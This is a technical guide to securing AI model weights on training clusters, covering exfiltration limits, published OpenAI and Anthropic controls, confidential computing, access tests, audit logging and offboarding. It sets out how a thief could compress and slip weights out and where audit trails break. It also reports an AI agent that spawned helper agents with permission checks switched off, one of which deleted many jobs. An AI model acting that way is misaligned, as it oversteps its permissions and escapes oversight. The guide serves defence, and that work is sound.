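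The last column comes from Brown and colleagues, who studied how far a thief could compress a model if she retrained it afterwards. She can compress it more than usual because she doesn't need the compressed model to run quickly and can spend days retraining it. The researchers split the weights into groups, replaced each group with the nearest entry from a short list, and repeated this on the remaining errors. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they reached 16-fold compression and lost 1.6% of accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Retraining took a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training. A 7-billion-parameter model, retrained far less, scored 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, compared with 25% for guessing.

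Larger models may compress further. Brown and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 70B might shrink 160-fold, judging by how closely its compressed weights matched the originals. They didn't show that the repaired model would work at that size. If it did, the thief could send the 875 MB in two hours at 1 megabit per second. RAND's 1% ceiling would allow that much data out in under eight months.

A slow theft leaves more time for someone to notice it. If the defenders have a 10% chance of catching the thief on any given day, a 13-day transfer succeeds about one time in four, and a 19-hour transfer about nine times in ten. A bandwidth limit therefore needs an alarm on the running total of data transferred for each account and destination, because without monitoring the thief may have as much time as she needs.

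Other weaknesses come from how an administrator sets the limit:

- **Many exits:** A limit of 1 megabit per second on each of 128 nodes lets the whole model out in under two and a half hours. The limit has to apply to the cluster's total.
- **Allowed destinations:** If researchers may reach a code-hosting site or a cloud storage service, a thief can open her own account there. Rules that list only the site's name will let her upload to it.
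- **Copies inside a cloud:** A command that copies files from one storage account to another moves them over the cloud provider's network and never touches the cluster's internet connection.
- **Disks and backups:** A person can carry 140 GB out in a pocket, and a backup service may have a fast connection of its own.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limiting the output of systems that can reach the weights. Some considered the limits an extremely useful defence that wouldn't hinder legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and do that work great harm. The supporters have the better case on a training cluster, where people mostly need to take out text and small files, though the critics' case is stronger for a public service with millions of users.

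### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's account from June 2024 describes research clusters run with Kubernetes on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A service called AccessManager sent each access request to the approvers named in a policy. Access to storage holding model weights needed approval from several people, and access to sensitive resources expired unless renewed. To reduce reliance on overly broad roles, GPT-4 suggested roles that would give people access to the resources they searched for, and humans checked the suggestions. The network blocked all outbound traffic except to listed destinations, and private links to cloud services kept that list short. OpenAI withheld the details of how it detected intruders.

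An allowlist offers little protection if a service that jobs are allowed to use can itself reach the internet, as OpenAI's shared package service could. That describes OpenAI's earlier setup, since the company rebuilt much of its research environment after the July 2026 incident. OpenAI also cut the number of employees with access to sensitive information, according to Futurism, which relays a Financial Times story.

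In May 2025, Anthropic introduced bandwidth limits that it called preliminary. It hoped eventually to set rates so low that even an intruder deep in its systems would have great difficulty getting the weights out unnoticed. Anthropic wrote that installing the limits had a side benefit, because its staff had to find out how data was leaving its systems. It did not give the rate.

The bandwidth limits were still in place in 2026. The February risk report lists them among ten notable controls, along with approval by a second employee and hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts. Two other controls close gaps that a bandwidth limit leaves. Cloud rules stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter, and sensitive systems reject commands from unapproved network locations, even with a valid token. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the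 company's next report, says the list again includes bandwidth limits and two-person approval. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which, so outsiders can't tell how completely the bandwidth limits apply.

Later that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had set its clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and had reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights. According to its safety roadmap, updated on 19 October, Anthropic has built a prototype that checks production answers against a specific set of weights, much as Rinberg and colleagues proposed. One of those colleagues works at Anthropic.

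### Objections from researchers and administrators

Researchers rightly object that closed jobs slow down debugging. If a fault takes ten attempts to find, and each attempt takes 15 minutes in a closed job but two minutes from a shell, the researcher loses more than two hours. OpenAI reported great cost and delays when it tightened its environments. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that fully isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments and run real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It also planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolation soon.

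An organisation can reduce the delay, but not remove it, by letting people debug on random weights first, returning full error messages from closed jobs, and approving short grants quickly. The arrangement makes sense for a model whose theft would do serious harm, but probably not for one the organisation plans to publish next month.

Administrators worry that exceptions become permanent. In 2024, OpenAI called some exceptions vital to research and said that they needed compensating controls. A year later, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses among its unfinished work. The blog post on Anthropic's August 2026 report describes a forgotten exception on a cluster with very sensitive resources, where old instructions led an AI agent to start helper agents with their permission checks switched off. One helper deleted a large number of jobs. No monitoring covered the agents, so the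 deletion was discovered only because the jobs were missing.

Every exception should have an owner, expire automatically on a set date, and leave logging on. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that outside contractors used the company's models for 11 months without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging of what they would have caught.

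Approvers may also grant every request. In a similar case at Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and the company is now tightening the criteria for doing so. Reviewing access requests is different work, but it involves much the same pressure to clear a queue.

Cutting the number of requests helps most. If 40 people each ask for access twice a day, the approvers will get 80 requests a day and stop reading them. With a served model and a launcher, project A might need four a week, and an approver can ask what each is for. The system should also notify Ana by phone of any request in her name, so that she can report one she didn't make. A manager can occasionally submit an unjustified request to see whether anyone refuses it. If no approver answers a request, the system should refuse it. OpenAI now applies a similar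 rule to its most serious monitoring alerts and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

### Confidential computing on GPUs

All the designs so far leave the 12 administrators on the list of effective readers. Confidential computing could take most of them off it. The processor and GPU keep a job's memory encrypted or closed to the rest of the machine, including its root user. They also prove to a distant service what they are running, which engineers call attestation. A job would start like this:

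1. The node starts the job in a protected virtual machine, and the processor records a cryptographic fingerprint of the software in it.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint. The GPU proves that it is genuine and in its protected mode.
3. A key service compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If it matches, the service releases the key to the checkpoint.
4. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.

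OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes a stronger version in which the weights stay encrypted until they reach the GPU. An organisation could encrypt them for a particular group of GPUs, so that a stolen checkpoint would be useless on any others.

With this in place, a platform administrator with root on the node, or a storage administrator with the encrypted files, could no longer read the weights. If three new people run the key service and the 12 researchers keep running their own code, project A has 15 effective readers instead of 24. Ana can still read the weights if an approved image gives her a shell.

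Confidential computing is therefore most useful together with a launcher. Without confidential computing, an administrator can replace the reviewed program or read its memory. The key service can prevent this by giving the key only to the program that the reviewers approved, running in protected memory. If the eight researchers who don't need their own code use the server and launcher, the seven remaining effective readers are four researchers and the three people who run the key service. Requiring two of those three to approve every change to the list of approved programs would leave only the four researchers.

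RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, and RAND made it part of security level 4, which is meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers. In mid-2024, RAND considered the technology not yet ready for production. OpenAI warned that year that the older versions for ordinary processors had had a number of vulnerabilities and that the GPU versions shouldn't be expected to be flawless. Large training jobs also need encryption between nodes, because someone who controls the network can read any weights that GPUs exchange unencrypted over InfiniBand. A team should test its real training code with confidential computing turned on, at full scale, before it removes any administrator from the list of people who can access the weights.

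## Testing the controls and removing old access

A role or mount rule that was correct when written can stop working after an upgrade, a new volume or a change of staff. The most reliable check is to try the forbidden action from an ordinary account. To do this, project A's administrator creates an account called `outsider` with the same groups and Slurm association as Carl, who works on another project. Each test also needs a run that should succeed, because a command can fail for reasons unrelated to access control.

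### Four tests

#### Ask Kubernetes what a user may do

Logged in as `outsider`, the administrator runs:

```
kubectl auth can-i create pods -n project-a-weights
kubectl auth can-i create jobs.batch -n project-a-weights
kubectl auth can-i create pods --subresource=exec -n project-a-weights
kubectl auth can-i get secrets -n project-a-weights
kubectl auth can-i get nodes --subresource=proxy
kubectl auth can-i --list -n project-a-weights
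```

The first five commands should print `no`. The last command lists everything the account may do in the namespace, which should be little more than checking its own permissions. Ana should get `yes` for the second command, since her role lets her create Jobs.

Checking another user's access with `--as` requires the right to impersonate that user, according to the Arch Linux manual page. A nightly script that may impersonate Ana would count as an effective reader, so logging in as `outsider` is safer. For scripts, Kubernetes' *kubectl auth* lists a `--quiet` option that returns only an exit code. An expired login and a `no` both give a nonzero code, so a test that expects `no` can appear to pass when its login has expired.

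These commands check roles but don't check what a pod contains. To test the rule on UIDs, the administrator can write a pod description that sets Ana's UID, 5136, and submit it to another project's namespace with `kubectl create --dry-run=server -f as-ana.yaml`. The API server runs its admission checks without creating the pod, and should refuse the request.

#### Submit a job to the closed partition

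```
srun --account=general --partition=project_a --time=1 hostname
```

Slurm should refuse this job from `outsider` with "Invalid account or account/partition combination specified". If the command prints a node name, the partition is open to `outsider`.

#### Read a dummy checkpoint from another project's node

The administrator puts a file of random data in `/project_a/released`, with the owner, group and mode of a real checkpoint and an identifying first line. Then, as root on a general node:

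```
mkdir -p /mnt/test
mount -t lustre 10.20.0.1@tcp:/lustre /mnt/test
ls /mnt/test
su ana -c 'head -n 1 /mnt/test/project_a/released/dummy.bin'
```

The listing should show only the general directories, and the last command should fail with "No such file or directory". On one of project A's nodes, Ana should be able to read the line. Running the test as Carl would prove less, because he might get "Permission denied", which shows only that file permissions work.

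The dummy can stay there afterwards. Nobody has a reason to open it except for a test or backup, so any other read should raise an alert.

#### Reach an outside address from a restricted job

From a closed job, the administrator tries to reach a server that the organisation runs outside the cluster. The addresses here are placeholders:

```
curl --max-time 10 https://192.0.2.10/
curl --max-time 10 https://probe.example.org/
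getent hosts test-1204.probe.example.org
```

All three commands should fail, but the first should succeed when run from a machine with internet access. The first is needed even if the second fails, because the second may fail only at the name lookup. The administrator should also check the name server's logs for `probe.example.org`. If the third query arrived there, the job can still send data out through DNS. Another useful test is to try fetching the outside page through every service the job may use, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a shared package service.

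If a control breaks on a random day, a quarterly test finds the fault after about 45 days on average, and a nightly test after 12 hours. OpenAI has automated its own testing and runs it continuously. The first, second and fourth tests are easy to automate. The third needs root access on a general node, so an administrator might run it monthly and after every storage change.

### What the records show

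| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes audit log | Who asked the API server to do what, when and from which address | What programs do inside containers |
| Slurm accounting | Each job's user, account, nodes and times | The files that the job opened |
| Filesystem audit log | The UID, node, file and time of each recorded open | The person behind the UID, and how much she copied |

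Any of these may be off or incomplete. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, the API server logs nothing unless an administrator gives it a policy file. It applies the first rule that matches a request, and a request that matches no rule leaves no record, as Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* explains. A policy for project A could look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: audit.k8s.io/v1
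kind: Policy
omitStages: ["RequestReceived"]
rules:
- level: Metadata
  resources:
  - group: ""
    resources: ["secrets", "configmaps", "serviceaccounts/token"]
- level: Request
  verbs: ["create", "update", "patch", "delete"]
  resources:
  - group: ""
    resources: ["pods", "pods/binding", "persistentvolumes"]
  - group: "batch"
    resources: ["jobs"]
- level: Metadata
```

`Metadata` records who made the request and which resource it was for. `Request` adds the request body, which for a pod includes its UID and volumes. The first rule keeps the contents of Secrets out of the log. The last rule covers everything else, including shells opened in pods. A site that uses training operators should add their job types to the second rule.

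Logs can also lose events. If the API server sends events to another machine, it holds up to 10,000 of them by default and drops the rest. At 200 events a second, that buffer would fill in 50 seconds if the receiving machine stopped. The metric `apiserver_audit_error_total` counts the losses. On HPE's Cray systems, Kubernetes audit logging is off by default. Once enabled, it keeps at most 1 GB on each management node that runs the API server, according to HPE's *Audit Logs*. With events of about 1 KB each, 200 a second would fill that space in 83 minutes, so a site needs to copy the log elsewhere.

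Lustre can record file access in its changelogs, but by default it leaves out both successful and denied attempts to open a file. Lustre's manual gives the command that turns on every type of record:

```
lctl set_param mdd.lustre-MDT0000.changelog_mask=ALL
```

The administrator must also register a reader for the log with `lctl changelog_register`, and repeat both steps for each metadata server target. Lustre combines a user's repeated opens of the same file into one entry until the user closes it. By default, it records at most one denied attempt per user and file every 60 seconds.

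Buisson (2017), in *Lustre Audit with Changelogs*, measured changelog records at about 125 bytes each. Reading 10,000 files added 20,000 records, so a million reads a day would add about 250 MB. In his test with 32 client machines under heavy load, writing the changelog became the bottleneck. Administrators can turn auditing off for a group of nodes. Doing so for general nodes is risky even though they can't mount the checkpoints, because if that mount rule failed, a theft from those nodes would leave no record.

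Other filesystems have similar gaps. WEKA's *Audit and forwarding management* describes a log that is off by default and often omits repeated opens, though it marks periods in which it may have lost events. WEKA looks up a file's path shortly after the event, so if someone renames a directory in between, the record shows the new path. The inode number is a safer way to identify the file.

### Tracing a read back to a person

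Suppose an investigator wants to know who read a released checkpoint on the night of 3 December. The command `lfs path2fid` gives Lustre's identifier for the file, and a search of the changelog finds this record, shortened here:

```
10OPEN 02:14:07 2026.12.03 u=5136:5136 nid=10.20.1.9@tcp m=r--
```

UID 5136 opened the file for reading from the address 10.20.1.9, which belongs to node `gpu009`. The investigator then lists the jobs on that node at that time:

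```
sacct --allusers -X --nodelist=gpu009 \
  --starttime=2026-12-03T02:14:00 --endtime=2026-12-03T02:15:00 \
  --format=JobID,User,UID,Account,Start,End,SubmitLine%80
```

If job 48213, which Ana submitted at 23:50, is the only job with UID 5136, it probably opened the file. The login node's records show where her session came from, but not whether she typed the command herself or an AI agent issued it under her login.

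Lustre can attach a job number to its records. It takes the number from an environment variable in the user's own program, usually `SLURM_JOB_ID`, which Ana's program could set to a colleague's job number. The node, UID and time are therefore better evidence, but the job number is still useful when Ana has two jobs on the same node.

On Kubernetes, the investigator starts from the same node and time:

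1. The `pods/binding` events show which pods the scheduler placed on the node.
2. The event that created each pod shows its UID and volumes, and the Job it belongs to. The username is usually that of the Job controller.
3. The event that created the Job has Ana's username.

A job may have started weeks before the read, so the logs have to go back at least that far. SchedMD documents separate settings for purging records of jobs and of administrative changes, and Slurm deletes purged records permanently unless the site archives them. The machines' clocks need to agree, and the investigator should convert all times to UTC before comparing them.

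### Where the trail breaks

**Shared service accounts.** If the launcher opened the file, the filesystem records `pa_launch` as the user. Only the launcher's log can connect that job to Ana, so it should record the username, job number and checkpoint for every request. Impersonation is easier to trace because the audit event has a separate field for the impersonated user, as GoLinuxCloud's *Kubernetes Audit Logging with Policy Examples* shows.

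**Root on a node.** An intruder with root can read the file under Ana's UID and delete the node's local logs, but the filesystem's record still has the node's address. If Ana had no job or session there at the time, someone should investigate the read the same day. IBM's *Introduction to file audit logging* says its records include root access directly on nodes. But an intruder who copies weights from the memory of a running job doesn't open the file, so the filesystem's record won't show the copying.

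**Shells in pods.** The audit log shows who opened the shell and the command that started it. It doesn't show what she typed afterwards.

Requests sent straight to a kubelet don't appear in the Kubernetes audit log, but Aqua Security, a container security company, notes that the log can record the permission check the kubelet makes with the API server. A firewall that lets only the API server and approved monitoring tools reach port 10250 forces other callers to go through the API server, which logs their requests. Elastic's rule *Potential Direct Kubelet Access via Process Arguments* searches for commands that contain a kubelet address, but it would miss a program that builds the address internally.

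Someone with access to the etcd database can bypass the API server and read or change Kubernetes objects without leaving an audit record. Someone with root on a node can also bypass it, by starting a pod from a file placed in a directory that the kubelet watches. According to the Kubernetes documentation, if this file names an invalid namespace, the pod doesn't appear in the API at all.

The logs should go to a separate machine where the cluster's administrators can't change or delete them. Otherwise, anyone with administrator rights could read a checkpoint and remove the evidence.

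### When someone leaves or changes project

If Ana leaves the organisation, the administrator works through these steps in order:

| Step | What to do | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Logins | Disable her central account, remove her SSH keys and end her sessions | Her old key no longer works |
| 2. Groups and roles | Remove her from every project group, role binding and Slurm association | `id ana` lists no project groups |
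| 3. Running work | Cancel her remaining jobs, training objects and scheduled tasks | `squeue --user=ana` and a search for her Kubernetes Jobs find nothing |
| 4. Tokens and keys | Replace every shared secret she could read | The old keys no longer work |
| 5. Files | Give her files a new owner and delete stray copies of checkpoints | `find /lustre -uid 5136` finds nothing |
| 6. Names | Retire her username and UID | The directory keeps both in a disabled entry |

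On many Linux systems, a departing user can still log in with an SSH key after her password is locked. Deleting her Slurm associations normally cancels her jobs, but it doesn't stop an AI agent that has its own account. Each agent therefore needs a named owner, and someone has to take it over or shut it down when that owner leaves.

For Kubernetes, the administrator has to check every login method the cluster accepts. Client certificates are the hardest to deal with because, according to Kubernetes' *Security* documentation, they can't be revoked individually and they fix the user's groups until they expire. If Ana has a one-year certificate that lists the group `project-a-researchers`, she keeps that group's rights even after she is removed from the directory. To end her access, the administrator could bind the role to a new group instead and give the other 11 members new credentials, or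 replace the certificate authority, which disrupts the whole cluster. Short-lived logins through the organisation's central service avoid the problem.

A new user given Ana's old UID, 5136, would own any files she left behind, including those in old snapshots and restored backups. Reusing a username also carries over old rights in Slurm and, according to the Kubernetes documentation, in Kubernetes. Linux has more than four billion UIDs, so there is no need to reuse one.

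People who change projects are easier to miss because their logins should keep working. If five people a year move out of `project_a` and nobody removes their access, the project gains ten unnecessary readers in two years. For Slurm, SchedMD's procedure is to add the new association and then delete the old one, which is safe because associations don't control access to files. Linux groups should change in the opposite order. If Ana joins `project_b` before she leaves `project_a`, her programs can read one project's checkpoints and write them into the other's directory. The administrator should remove her from the old group, end her sessions and jobs, and then add her to the new group.

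### Emergency administrator access

Administrators sometimes need root or full Kubernetes rights to repair an outage, but they don't need them all the time. On the example cluster, the eight platform and four storage administrators could work with limited roles and request full access when something breaks:

1. An administrator on call states the reason, the systems and the time she needs, up to four hours.
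2. Another administrator approves the request. Nobody can approve her own, and no single person can change the approval system.
3. The system issues a temporary credential, records the session on a separate machine and notifies the security team.
4. The credential expires, and the system ends any sessions and jobs that used it.
5. Within two working days, someone outside the platform team reviews what she did.

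A Kubernetes role binding has no expiry date, so a temporary binding lasts until a person or script deletes it. A client certificate valid for four hours is safer, because the API server rejects it after it expires, even if the cleanup script fails. Kubernetes cannot revoke a client certificate, but this matters much less for a certificate that lasts four hours than for one that lasts a year.

The reviewer should first look for access that could outlast the emergency. An administrator with four hours of emergency access could create another role binding, add an SSH key or copy Slurm's shared key. The reviewer should compare the roles and keys from before and after those four hours, then check whether the administrator opened any checkpoints and, if so, whether the repair required it.

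The approval system may be down during an outage, so the organisation can keep one sealed credential that takes two people to open. Any use of it should trigger an alert, and the administrators should replace it afterwards. If possible, it shouldn't belong to the `system:masters` group, which bypasses RBAC. Administrators can check that the credential still works by opening and using it in a drill twice a year.

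### Counting the readers again

Project A began with 52 effective readers, or 162 including everyone who could get the weights with one node-level flaw.

| Arrangement | Researchers | Administrators | Effective readers | With one node-level flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared namespace, nodes and storage | 40 | 12 | 52 | 162 |
| Separate namespace for the weights | 12 | 12 | 24 | 162 |
| Separate nodes, and storage open only to them | 12 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
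| Three administrators with active grants, nine without | 12 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Nine researchers use only the launcher or served model | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Reserving nodes and restricting storage don't change the ordinary count, but they remove 138 people from the count that allows for a node-level flaw. The figures of 15 and 6 apply while three administrators are working on a problem, since the number of active grants changes from hour to hour.

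These totals assume that the other nine administrators have no root access, keys or backups that would let them read the weights. They also assume that no credential on a general node works on project A's nodes, which rules out a shared Slurm key, and that the storage servers check more than a node's address to verify its identity. Like the first count, the totals leave out service accounts. Including the accounts that run the served model and launcher would raise the total of 6 to 8. The last row also assumes that only three researchers need to run their own code on the weights, one fewer than in the earlier example.

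One mistake can undo most of the gain:

| Failure | 15 becomes | 6 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| A role binding lets the 28 evaluators create pods in the weights namespace | 43 | 34 |
| Grants stay active, and all 12 administrators eventually have one | 24 | 15 |
| Ten backup operators can restore readable copies | 25 | 16 |
| The launcher lets its nine users save weights where they can read them | 15 | 15 |
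| Someone leaves a checkpoint in scratch that everyone can read | 162 | 162 |
| General nodes share project A's Slurm key, and an attacker needs one flaw to get it | Up to 162 | Up to 162 |

The scratch copy is the more likely of the two worst failures because one careless command can cause it, without an attacker. The weekly search for large files is therefore as important as the more elaborate controls.

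### Signs that the controls have decayed

A reviewer could start with these thresholds on a cluster of this size and adjust them after a few months. They are not an industry standard.

| What to check | When to act |
|---|---|
| Effective readers, recounted monthly | Any reader whom nobody approved |
| Project members who haven't opened a checkpoint in 90 days | More than two of the 12 |
| The nightly access tests | One unexpected result, or three nights without a result |
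| Former staff with a working login, token or job | Any after 24 hours |
| Administrator grants | Any still active after its end time, or more than five a month for the same task |
| Access requests | No refusals in six months, including of a deliberately unjustified request |
| Audit logs | Any lost events, or an hour without records from a busy system |
| Checkpoint reads that match no job or session | More than 1% in a week, or any read of the dummy file |
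| Large files missing from the checkpoint register | Any older than seven days |
| Files in project storage whose UID belongs to nobody | Any |
| Exceptions to the pod or network rules | Any without an owner, or past its end date |

If an administrator is granted full access more than five times a month for the same task, her everyday role is usually too narrow. Adding the one permission she needs is safer than repeatedly approving full access. If members appear not to have opened a checkpoint in 90 days, the reviewer should ask them before removing their access, since Lustre may have combined their reads and some may have used copies elsewhere.
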